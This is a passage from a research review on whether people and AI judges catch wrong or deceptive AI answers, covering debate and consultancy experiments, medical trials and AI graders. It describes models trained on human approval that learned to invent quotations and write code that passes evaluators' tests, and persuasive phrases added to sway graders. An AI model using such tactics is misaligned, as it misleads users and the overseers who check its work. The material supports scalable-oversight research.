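Marking every solution wrong would have earned a score of 90%, higher than any group's average. With plain text, the university students must have accepted between 18% and 29% of the wrong solutions, depending on how they judged the correct ones, which is a high rate for arithmetic meant for children.

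All three interactive layouts led to more correct judgments than plain text, and the differences in time could be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues report identical test results for accuracy, finding the wrong step and time, which is almost certainly a copying error, but their separate comparisons between layouts do not depend on those results. Since the reasoning was the same in every group, the higher accuracy supports the idea that people catch more errors when checking takes less effort.

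Skilled readers don't necessarily make more mistakes on harder problems. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 undergraduates who had passed a placement test to judge an AI's answers to problems at the level of the American Mathematics Competitions. Half of the answers were wrong. The students judged 83.6% correctly when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the AI's explanation. With about 150 judgments in each condition, the difference could easily be due to chance.

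These students could apparently work out most of the answers themselves, so the explanations added little. The errors were also accidental. Zhu and colleagues found signs that training models to write responses people prefer makes such errors harder to spot, but they tested this with AI raters.

### Being able and willing to check

In the study by Sun and colleagues, people caught wrong answers about as often as they solved problems themselves. This suggests that a reader's own ability limits how much checking can achieve. However, these are group averages, so they don't establish that the people who missed errors were the ones who couldn't solve the problems.

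Ability alone may not be enough to resist a deceptive AI. Jones and colleagues asked participants how much they had studied physics, logic and probability. Those who had studied more gave more correct answers at the start, but the AI persuaded them just as easily. Only 3% of these self-ratings were "advanced", so this comparison provides little evidence about physicists or mathematicians. People who enjoy thinking hard were slightly more resistant, and the AI's success rate fell by about 4 points for each standard deviation increase in this trait.

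In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people read reasoning produced by AI models and answered questions about which steps depended on which. They got 29% right, and neither taking longer nor having a background in science or mathematics was associated with better results. However, the questions were about how the model had reached its answer, and readers can often check whether an answer is right without knowing that.

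People can check a mathematical solution for themselves, but this helps only those who know the method and take the time to use it. It is still unclear how well checking works against a capable deceiver, because none of these studies gave unhurried readers solutions from a model trained to mislead them.

Rejecting an AI's wrong answers also doesn't seem to make people more suspicious of the AI. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants got no feedback and often rejected the AI's wrong answers on questions they felt sure about. When they reached a question they were unsure about, the AI persuaded 89% of them if it had argued for four wrong answers before, and 90% if it had argued for four right ones.

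## Reading comprehension, with programming as a comparison

Experimenters can use questions about a long text to vary how easily people can check an answer while keeping the subject the same. The answer is always in the text, but experimenters can hide the text, show a few quotations, or show all of it for a few minutes. Having the text seems to help less than one might expect. People who never saw it accepted a skilled adviser's wrong answer about 40% of the time. People who had all of it for three minutes accepted wrong answers at least as often, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

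Most of this research uses a dataset of multiple-choice questions about texts, which Pang, Parrish and colleagues introduced in *QuALITY* (2021). The texts average about 5,000 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and take most people 15 to 20 minutes to read. People working under a tight time limit could answer only half of the questions, so skimming or searching for a key word often isn't enough. Without that limit, human accuracy was 93.5%.

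Researchers who study deception usually choose the questions about old science fiction stories, which few participants will have read. Participants can't know the plot of an obscure 1950s story from general knowledge, so prior knowledge gives them almost no protection against deception. The researchers also usually reduce the four answers to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one.

### Ninety seconds with the story

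In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to stand in for an AI system and argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations from the story. Each time a reader chose the answer a writer had argued for, the writer earned 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong.

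A deceptive argument can rest on a genuine quotation. One question is about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. The correct answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer who argued for the wrong answer accurately quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, and added that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. Elsewhere in the story, the ship explains that its masters want to question and examine the passengers.

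The readers were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question and earned 40 cents for each correct answer. Everyone could see the whole story. Some also got the quotations, which they could click to see in the story, and others got the quotations and the arguments for both answers. The table shows accuracy for three groups of questions, sorted by which earlier readers had found the wrong answer tempting.

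| Help besides the story | Tempting to hurried and careful readers | Tempting to hurried readers only | Tempting to careful readers only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.0% | 70.2% | 62.5% |
| Quotations | 73.3% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| Quotations and arguments | 71.7% | 71.2% | 67.7% |

Quotations raised accuracy in all three groups by 4 to 10 points, and adding arguments then lowered it by 2 to 5 points. This drop is small, and Parrish and colleagues conclude that the arguments had no clear effect. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the workers said they had decided to ignore the arguments. Workers who reported reading the quotations were more accurate than those who didn't, but there was no such difference for the arguments.

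Ninety seconds is very little time for a story of this length. The team's follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), allowed five minutes per judgment, used the 16 best judges from a pool of 32, and let them decline to answer. Judges chose the wrong answer 17% of the time when they had the story and quotations, 20% when they also had arguments, and 21% when they had counter-arguments as well. When the researchers raised the penalty for mistakes, judges declined more often and chose the wrong answer about 13% of the time, with or without arguments. None of the differences between judges with and without arguments were statistically significant.

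In both experiments, everyone who read an argument for the wrong answer also read one for the right answer, so the results don't show what a deceptive adviser can do alone.

### One adviser and a hidden story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested lone advisers in a set-up called consultancy. The adviser had read the story and argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. The judge never saw the story but could ask questions for as many rounds as they liked, though each round slightly lowered their score. In each round the adviser could write up to 1,500 characters, including up to 500 of quotations that the software marked as genuine.

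The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both advisers and judges. When a human adviser argued for the wrong answer, judges chose the right one 60% of the time. Their average accuracy with human advisers was 74%, which implies about 88% accuracy when the adviser was honest, assuming equal numbers of honest and dishonest sessions.

Judges usually began close to 50% confidence in each answer, so it is reasonable to guess that they would have been right about 50% of the time without an adviser. On that assumption, honest advisers raised accuracy by almost 40 points, and dishonest advisers did not lower it. Judges with dishonest advisers were right 60% of the time, so they may have learned something from them, but with about 48 such sessions, the 10-point difference could be chance.

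So the movement gap strongly favors honesty, unlike in Danry and colleagues' main experiment. One reason is that deceptive advisers couldn't invent quotations. Another is that the judges knew the adviser might be lying, and many had played the liar themselves, so they were warier than most people are with a chatbot.

The most common cause of mistakes was missing evidence: in 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong judgment, the judge had not gotten a dishonest adviser to reveal a crucial passage. Judges saw only 5.8% of the story in the average human consultancy, and the adviser chose which parts. Certification guarantees that a quotation is real, but it doesn't show the judge what the adviser left out.

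Michael and colleagues also used GPT-4 as an adviser, and it rarely deceived the judges. Judges were 87% accurate when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% accurate when it argued for the right one. That 13-point gap could be chance, since there were only 76 sessions in all. But GPT-4 persuaded judges of the wrong answer just 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human advisers, and a difference that large is probably real. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much text per round as the human advisers, and about a quarter of its quotations were repeats. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges often caught GPT-4 in a clumsy lie and could then tell which answer it had been assigned.

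### A more persuasive AI adviser

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a stronger AI adviser on the same kind of story. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of the model picked the most persuasive one. A tool marked quotations as verified if they exactly matched the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only those.

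The 21 human judges were selected from a group of 30 after training and a test. They were 78% accurate with a single adviser. Without help, people answered 60% of questions correctly, though on a different set of questions.

Khan and colleagues show the results for honest and dishonest advisers separately only in a chart, but their error analysis allows an estimate:

1. Judges were wrong in 22 of every 100 consultancies.
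2. In 74% of those cases, or about 16, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest adviser.
3. About 50 of every 100 advisers were dishonest, so they succeeded at least 16 times out of 50, or 33% of the time.
4. If every one of the 22 errors involved a dishonest adviser, they succeeded 44% of the time.

Accuracy with a dishonest AI adviser was therefore somewhere between 56% and 67%, close to the 60% that people achieved without help, so again there is no clear accuracy loss. But the AI's success rate was similar to that of Michael and colleagues' human debaters, and at least twice that of their GPT-4 adviser. The judges and questions were different, so better lying may not explain all of the increase. Khan and colleagues also tested two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, and both were much less persuasive to human judges.

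Verified quotations limited the damage. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest adviser could invent another version of the story. AI judges in the same set-up were most accurate when they saw only quotations and least accurate when they saw only arguments.

An opponent can supply the evidence that a dishonest adviser leaves out. In debates between two advisers, judges were 84% accurate with human debaters and 88% accurate with Khan and colleagues' AI debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gives similar reasons for the weakness of lone advisers: the judge doesn't know how strong the case for the other answer is and can't compare it with the adviser's, and nobody stops the adviser from exploiting the judge. But the opponent has to choose good evidence. When judges chose the wrong answer, the most common problem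 was that the honest AI debater had picked poor quotations.

### Lone advisers without a source text

Two newer experiments used factual claims instead of a hidden story. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known developments in science and technology. People's accuracy went from 51% to 49% with a lone adviser, a change that could be due to chance, and from 41% to 58% with a debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. Accuracy in that experiment went from 61% to 60% with a lone adviser and from 63% to 70% with a debate.

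We can compare these averages with the story experiments by converting them to a truth advantage. If the adviser argues for the right answer half of the time:

Truth advantage = 2 × average accuracy − 1

The truth advantage was 48 points for Michael and colleagues' human advisers and 56 for Khan and colleagues' AI adviser. For Carro and colleagues it was about −2, so Claude was about as persuasive when it argued for a false claim as when it argued for a true one. Before people talked to an adviser, the truth advantage would have been about 0, 20 and 2 points respectively, so prior knowledge doesn't explain the difference between the studies.

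Verified quotations are a plausible explanation, because they give an honest adviser something a dishonest one can't fake. But Carro and colleagues also used a much newer model and ordinary participants who judged one case each, while the story experiments used practiced judges. Their participants started with opinions, and the researchers chose the claims so that many of those opinions would be wrong. The experiments don't show how much each difference contributed.

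### Training a model on human approval

The advisers in these experiments argued for wrong answers because the researchers had told them to. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a model could become more misleading without being told to. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train chatbots. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers with high predicted ratings. The training may reward convincing mistakes if people sometimes approve of them.

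The researchers tested this on QuALITY questions and on programming problems from a benchmark called APPS. For QuALITY they trained two versions of a small model, Llama 2. One used ratings predicted from the decisions of Khan and colleagues' judges, and the other used preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. For programming they trained another small model, DeepSeek Coder. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a rating model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

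People then evaluated the models' answers before and after training, without knowing which was which:

- For QuALITY, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes per question. They saw the whole text, the two possible answers, and the model's choice with its argument. A correct judgment earned $3 and an incorrect one $1.50.
- For programming, 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program. They could write their own test cases and run the program on them. The researchers disabled copying so that nobody could paste the code into ChatGPT.

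Each group evaluated answers to 250 questions or problems. The false positive rates below cover only the ones the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in difficulty can't explain the increase.

| | Change in approval | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY, trained on story judges' decisions | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
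| QuALITY, trained on Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right. People approved more answers mainly because they accepted more wrong ones. On QuALITY, the false positive rate rose by about 24 points in both versions, and on programming it rose by 18.

The evaluators put in effort both before and after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY questions in both cases, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). Most evaluators, not just a few unusually gullible ones, made more mistakes after the training (71% to 90%, depending on the version). The researchers had also dropped applicants who made too many errors in a practice phase, especially those who agreed with everything, so less careful readers might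 do even worse.

### How the wrong answers became more convincing

On QuALITY, the models invented evidence both before and after training, but the trained models' inventions were more believable. One question about open-access journals, which are free to read, asked what effect redirecting funds would have. The trained model chose the wrong answer, that publishers would have more money, and supported it with invented quotations containing precise figures, such as a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. Even if real, these figures wouldn't show that publishers gain anything, but an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

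The trained models were also better at selecting real quotations. In one story, the Belphins are robots, but both the original and the trained model argued that they were an alien race. Evaluators noticed that the original model's quotation didn't rule out robots. They accepted the trained model's quotations, which were about coming from beyond the stars.

Before training, the model sometimes started by defending one answer but ended up supporting the other. Such contradictions help readers catch errors, as Si and colleagues found with GPT-3.5. After training, its arguments supported one answer throughout, and their mistakes were more often subtle errors about cause and effect.

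In programming, the trained model wrote programs that passed the tests people were likely to try. The APPS benchmark has an average of 34 tests per problem, and a program must pass all of them to count as correct. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests. One program from the trained model passed four tests written by an evaluator, who was then certain it was correct. It passed only 27% of the benchmark's tests.

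The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (short, named pieces of code that each do one job) and more tangled combinations of loops and conditions. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests.

After training, the model also made fewer common mistakes. One problem asks whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. Before training, the model's program looked up the previous two customers without checking that they existed, and evaluators spotted this easily. The trained model's program didn't have this flaw and passed all five of an evaluator's tests, but it was still wrong.

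The models chose their own answers, and training rewarded whatever won approval. Nobody had told them to mislead people, whereas the adviser in the consultancies was told to defend a particular answer. The result doesn't show that the models knew their answers were wrong.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. They had people evaluate 160 of the 250 questions for each task. These models became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less than in the main experiments. On QuALITY, their arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "not sure", which didn't count as approval. The reward therefore seems to matter more than training itself.

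### A disputed result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) challenged these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. In their view, the bugs made the training unrealistic and let the model easily earn high rewards without doing the task well. After correcting the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims, but they did not repeat the human evaluations.

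The design gives further reasons for caution. Khan and colleagues' judges had never seen the stories, so a model trained for their approval was unlikely to learn what readers with the story would reject. Wen and colleagues don't list the story among the rating model's inputs either, and without it a rating model can't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one.

In programming, the reward came from two simple tests. It matched human judgments fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between evaluators. But a program that passes both tests gets the full reward, so training doesn't encourage the model to make the rest of the program work.

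These objections concern whether ordinary training makes models more misleading, so they don't change how people responded to the finished arguments and programs. People who read the QuALITY arguments with the text in front of them accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers.

### How much does access to the source help?

The table compares the share of wrong answers that people accepted from a single AI or human source.

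| Source of the wrong answer | What people could consult | Accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | Certified quotations, with questions to the adviser | 13% |
| Human debaters (Michael and colleagues) | Certified quotations, with questions to the adviser | 40% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Verified quotations, with questions to the adviser | 33–44% |
| Llama 2 before training (Wen and colleagues) | The whole text for three minutes | 41–47% |
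| Llama 2 after training (Wen and colleagues) | The whole text for three minutes | 65–70% |
| DeepSeek Coder before training (Wen and colleagues) | The program and their own tests for ten minutes | 30% |
| DeepSeek Coder after training (Wen and colleagues) | The program and their own tests for ten minutes | 48% |

People with the whole text did no better than people who never saw it. The text may still have helped, because the judges with only quotations didn't have the time limit that the readers of the whole text had, and software had already checked their quotations. They also had more reason to expect a lie. In some of Khan and colleagues' sessions, GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions and people only read the result, but this made no clear difference to accuracy.

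Three minutes is also too short to fully check the answers to most QuALITY questions. At an ordinary reading speed, an evaluator can read less than a fifth of the text in that time. They might have time to look for one suspicious quotation, but finding evidence that the argument left out can require reading the rest.

Parrish and colleagues' experiments are better evidence about access because they varied the help people got while keeping the task the same. Pointing people to relevant passages raised their accuracy by 4 to 10 points, although they could already see the whole story. Adding arguments for both answers canceled some of the gain, perhaps by distracting people from the evidence. Wrong explanations likewise seemed to cancel some of the benefit of the Wikipedia passages in Si and colleagues' study.

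Evaluators accepted fewer wrong answers on programming than on QuALITY, before training (30% compared with 41–47%) and after (48% compared with 65–70%). This may be because being able to run a test helps more than having a text to search. But the difference could also arise because the programming evaluators were specialists, had more than three times as long per answer, and were judging the work of a different model.

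Also, one failed test proves that a program is wrong, but a program can pass several tests and still be wrong.

A few minutes with the source therefore doesn't reliably protect people from a convincing wrong argument. More time could change that, since people who read the whole text without an adviser rarely choose the wrong answer. None of these experiments gave readers both a lone deceptive adviser and enough time to read the story. A direct test would give the same deceptive argument to four groups, who would have no text, verified quotations, three minutes with the text or unlimited time with it. If the argument's effect nearly disappeared only in the last group, having enough time to check it would matter more than having the source.

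## AI judges tested on many kinds of task

Few researchers have tested the same deceptive adviser on reading, mathematics, science and programming, because each subject needs its own group of human judges. A language model can act as the judge at little cost, reading the adviser's argument and picking an answer, so researchers can run the same experiment on any questions with an answer key. They usually choose a judge weaker than the adviser, to imitate people supervising an AI system that knows more than they do. It is uncertain how well this works, since people and models have reacted differently to the same adviser.

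### Nine tasks in one design

The broadest comparison is *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), which dates from when models were far weaker than they are now. The researchers used models as judges to save money and time. They took 128 questions from each of nine tasks and collected about 5 million model responses. The adviser was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Each question had two possible answers, and the adviser argued for each in a separate session.

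The tasks belonged to three families:

- Hidden text (three tasks). Only the adviser saw the source, which was a QuALITY story, a short Wikipedia article or an expert's explanation of a hard science question. Software marked genuine quotations.
- Closed questions (five tasks). The judge and adviser had the same information. The questions covered school and college subjects, common misconceptions, advanced science, formal logic, and school mathematics in which the judge chose between two short programs.
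- Images (one task). Both models saw the pictures that went with college-level questions.

In all three task families, judges were less accurate with a single adviser than after a debate. On image questions, the judge was also significantly less accurate with an adviser than without one. Since the adviser argued for the right answer half the time, its arguments for wrong answers must have lowered accuracy more than its arguments for right answers raised it, which is a positive movement gap.

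Kenton and colleagues show judges' accuracy against wrong arguments only in charts, but they also describe tests in which the adviser argued for its own choice of answer. It chose correctly on 88% of hidden-text questions, 84% of closed questions and 71% of image questions. Judges found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. A judge that always agreed with the adviser would have been wrong most often on image questions (29%), because the adviser made more mistakes there.

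These sincere mistakes misled judges more than assigned wrong answers did. The researchers suggest this was because the questions were harder, since the adviser itself had gotten them wrong. This could also help explain why accidental errors fooled more people than deliberate ones in the health experiments.

In short debates, models usually won more often when they argued for the right answer, especially on closed questions. This may be because a right answer is easier to defend when the judge has all the information. But the advantage could also come from the judge's prior knowledge, since a judge can often answer closed questions without help.

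Judges sometimes chose wrongly even when they had everything they needed to check an answer. The researchers examined 12 debates about formal logic in which the strongest judge chose wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, although the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The causes were more varied in 12 failed debates about common misconceptions. In half of these, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had picked a reading that suited its answer.

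### Newer models on code and puzzles

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested newer models on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about patterns in colored grids. The adviser defended its own answer, so its wrong answers were again mistakes, not lies it had been told to tell. Its defense made judges more likely to accept the answer, whether right or wrong.

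The researchers then added a critic, a second model that could agree or disagree with the adviser. Adding the critic lowered the false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of the five pairs of models and made no clear difference in the other two.

In those two pairs, judges also checked answers less often when there was a critic. In a sample of correct verdicts on programming problems that the researchers reviewed, the judges had checked the answer in 82% and 67% of cases with a lone adviser, but in only 31% and 53% with a critic. With a critic, they often just summarized the critic's argument.

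Judges made different kinds of mistakes on the two tasks. They tended to adopt the adviser's way of looking at the pattern on the grid puzzles and to take shortcuts on code. Elasky and colleagues tested each pair of models on only one of the tasks, so we can't tell which task makes judges easier to mislead.

### People and a model judging the same claims

Carro and colleagues compare people and AI judges most directly. They also tested AI judges on their set of science and technology claims, with the same model as adviser and debater. The table shows how often people and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right answer.

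| Judge | Before a lone adviser | After | Before a debate | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 51% | 49% | 41% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 77% | 85% | 79% |

Claude Sonnet 4 could answer most of the questions without help, while people were close to guessing, so the model had much more accuracy to lose. Debate helped people but not Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy fell after debates, though that drop could be due to chance.

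The averages for a lone adviser also allow a rough estimate of the harm from wrong arguments:

1. The adviser argued for each answer in about half of the sessions.
2. Suppose that honest arguments did no harm. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy with an honest adviser was then between 84% and 100%.
3. For the overall average to be 77%, its accuracy with a dishonest adviser must have been between 53% and 69%.
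4. The accuracy loss was therefore between 16 and 31 points.

The same calculation tells us little about people, because their solo accuracy was so close to 50%.

The researchers also tried to give the model human-like misconceptions by telling it to hold a true or false general belief about each topic. After it heard from a lone adviser, its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with a true belief and rose from 11% to 21% with a false one. Debate instead slightly strengthened whichever belief the model started with. Its average accuracy barely changed after debates (52% to 51%), whereas people's rose by 16 points, so telling a model to hold a false belief apparently doesn't make it respond as a person with that belief would.

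Among other AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, from 72% to 48%. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, wrong advice sharply lowered the accuracy of two models on claims about COVID-19 and climate. A weak adviser swayed the smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, as much as a strong one did.

### Persuasive phrases in wrong mathematics

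An AI judge can also score a wrong solution higher because of a sentence unrelated to mathematics. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, had GPT-4o write solutions with errors in calculation, logic or notation. They used up to 100 problems from each of six datasets. Fourteen models then scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without added persuasion.

The researchers tried seven techniques. The averages below combine their published results for four judges on all six datasets.

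| Technique | What the added text does | Average change in score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Appeals to the judge's past assessments | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | Asks for credit in return for effort | +2.2% |
| Identity | Appeals to the judge's role as a logical model | +1.8% |
| Authority | Claims that an expert approved the solution | +1.5% |
| Flattery | Praises the judge's expertise | +0.4% |
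| Majority | Claims that most people agree | −0.7% |
| Pity | Mentions difficult circumstances | −1.0% |

Hwang and colleagues report a positive average for every technique because they average only the cases in which the score rose. The largest increase for these four judges was 8%, when GPT-3.5 graded solutions to competition problems and the solutions used the consistency technique. Combining two techniques raised scores more, by up to 10.6% for one judge.

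These effects are small compared with the scores the four judges gave wrong solutions without any persuasion, which averaged 2.6 to 4.4 out of 5 depending on the judge and dataset. Some of that may be fair partial credit, so these scores aren't a false positive rate. The most effective technique added only about a tenth of a point on average. Because the comparison was with unaltered solutions, part of the change could come from adding any sentence, persuasive or not.

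The kinds of mathematics that are most vulnerable differ from judge to judge, which suggests that no kind is more vulnerable in general. This table averages the change over all seven techniques.

| Problems | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 2.5 72B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | +1.7% | +1.1% | +0.5% | −1.6% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | +2.1% | +1.2% | +1.9% | −1.6% |
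| MathQA (word problems) | +2.1% | +1.8% | +2.0% | −0.7% |
| MMLU (school and college) | +1.3% | +0.6% | +3.5% | +1.6% |
| MATH (harder problems) | +1.0% | +0.3% | +2.4% | −1.0% |
| AMC (competition problems) | +0.9% | +1.3% | +4.2% | −1.2% |

Which of the six datasets was most vulnerable depended on the judge. Competition problems had the largest score increase with GPT-3.5 as the judge and the smallest with Qwen 2.5 14B. With the added text, GPT-4o gave lower scores on average for five of the six datasets, and it gave higher scores in only 14 of 42 combinations of technique and dataset.

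Simple countermeasures didn't reliably help. Telling Qwen 2.5 14B to ignore attempts at persuasion reduced the effect of some techniques but not others. Asking it to explain its reasoning tended to make the inflation worse, because its explanations often repeated the persuasive language.

### How much depends on the evaluation

Persuasion tests with AI judges also differ on which models are most persuasive. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published tests on the same 15 models. The tasks included defending a false fact, changing an opinion on a social issue and talking another model into donating money. Seven models came first on at least one test. Among the eight tests that gave reliable results, the average correlation between rankings was 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

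The choice of evaluator seems to affect the ranking of persuaders less than the choice of task does. The researchers normally used GPT-4.1 mini as the model to persuade and GPT-4o as the judge. When they put a Claude model in the persuaded role on two tests, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83. With a Claude model as the judge, the correlations on three tests were 0.97, 0.99 and 0.73.

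One reason is that some models refuse to deceive. In the test with false facts, each model wrote paragraphs supporting wrong answers to 120 questions. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the false claim in 64% of its paragraphs, which gave it a low score. When it argued for the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. It may have chosen to support the easier claims, but its low overall score still understates how well it can deceive.

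Refusals could distort comparisons between subjects in the same way. If a model writes deceptive explanations about geography but corrects false claims about vaccines, people will seem harder to deceive about vaccines. Researchers making such comparisons should therefore report refusals separately, as Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend for persuasion tests in general.

### What AI judges can tell us about people

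AI judges are useful for finding which features of a task might matter. Researchers can hide a text, add a critic or change the subject while keeping the judge the same, and then repeat the most interesting comparisons with people. It is much harder to infer the size of an effect on people from its size with AI judges.

Models and people know different things. A model may also have seen a test question and its answer during training, so it may reach a correct verdict from memory rather than by judging the argument. Kenton and colleagues warn that models probably know many of the facts in their Wikipedia task without seeing the articles.

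AI judges also differ from people in how effort affects them. A model doesn't get tired after its hundredth argument, while many of the people in reading experiments skimmed the text or ignored the arguments. If people are vulnerable because checking takes effort, tests with AI judges could make long texts and proofs look safer than they are. But the programming experiments showed that models don't always check either.

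Mathematics gives some idea of how much the skills can differ. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) asked six models, now outdated, to find the first wrong step in incorrect solutions. GPT-4o found it in 54% of solutions to school problems and 39% of solutions to harder ones. University students in Zhou and colleagues' study found the wrong step in 66% of solutions to school problems shown as plain text, though the solutions and errors were different.

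These models' ability to solve a problem was only weakly related to their ability to find the error in someone else's solution. Even with a correct solution to compare against, the best model found the first error in only 64% of the school problems. The two abilities may be more closely related in people, judging by Sun and colleagues' group averages.

Few of the tasks given to AI judges match those given to people closely enough to show whether subjects rank in the same order for both. On questions about stories the judges couldn't see, people and AI judges did better with debates than with a single adviser. On the science claims, debate helped people but not Claude Sonnet 4. None of these tests covers news headlines, and only the comparison by Carro and colleagues gave people and models claims from the same set with the same adviser. We therefore can't yet use results from AI judges to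 infer whether people are easier to deceive about health than about mathematics.

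## Professionals judging expert-level work

Doctors, programmers and mathematicians know far more about their subjects than quiz players know about trivia, but the work they judge takes much longer to check. Wrong AI advice still lowers their accuracy. In one medical experiment, accuracy fell by about 18 percentage points, slightly more than in Liu and colleagues' paid quiz. Most of this evidence concerns accidental errors, or errors that researchers planted in an AI's output, not deceptive explanations.

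### Clinicians with right, wrong and no advice

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from their symptoms, test results and chest X-rays. The clinicians were 73.0% accurate working alone. Their accuracy rose slightly when they saw a standard AI model's predictions and fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model.

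About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation that highlighted which features of the X-ray the model used. With the biased model, these could be irrelevant, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Clinicians know that low bone density doesn't cause pneumonia, yet the explanations recovered only 2.3 percentage points of the lost accuracy, and the 95% interval (−2.7 to 7.2) includes zero.

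Those explanations were pictures, not arguments. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a language model that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers with citations. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, saw the model's answer and sources, and could then change their own answer. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts also show what happened when the model was wrong:

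1. The model was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions.
2. The physicians' first answer was right in 48 of those 92 cases, or 52%.
3. They kept 31 of those 48 right answers, and none of their 44 wrong answers became right.
4. Their accuracy therefore fell to 31 out of 92, or 34%, an accuracy loss of about 18 points.

Wrong advice made the physicians lose 35% of the right answers they had started with, compared with 22% for participants in the paid quiz.

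| | No advice | Standard or right advice | Biased or wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jabbour and colleagues, prediction only | 73% | 76% | 62% |
| Jabbour and colleagues, with highlighted X-ray | 73% | 77% | 64% |
| Chanda and colleagues, questions the AI got right | 73% | 90% | – |
| Chanda and colleagues, questions the AI got wrong | 52% | – | 34% |

The medical trial closest to deliberate deception took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and their usual references. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors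 scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

Only half of the cases contained errors, so the drop on those cases was probably about 28 points. But no group worked without advice, so this figure combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. The doctors could also choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and only about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

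A follow-up with 72 physicians trained in AI, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a defense. Half of the physicians saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on medical tests, plus a colored rating, generated by three other AI models, for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings acted as a second opinion, like the opponent in a debate, but the trial can't separate their effect from that of the accuracy figure.

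### Citations and reasoning

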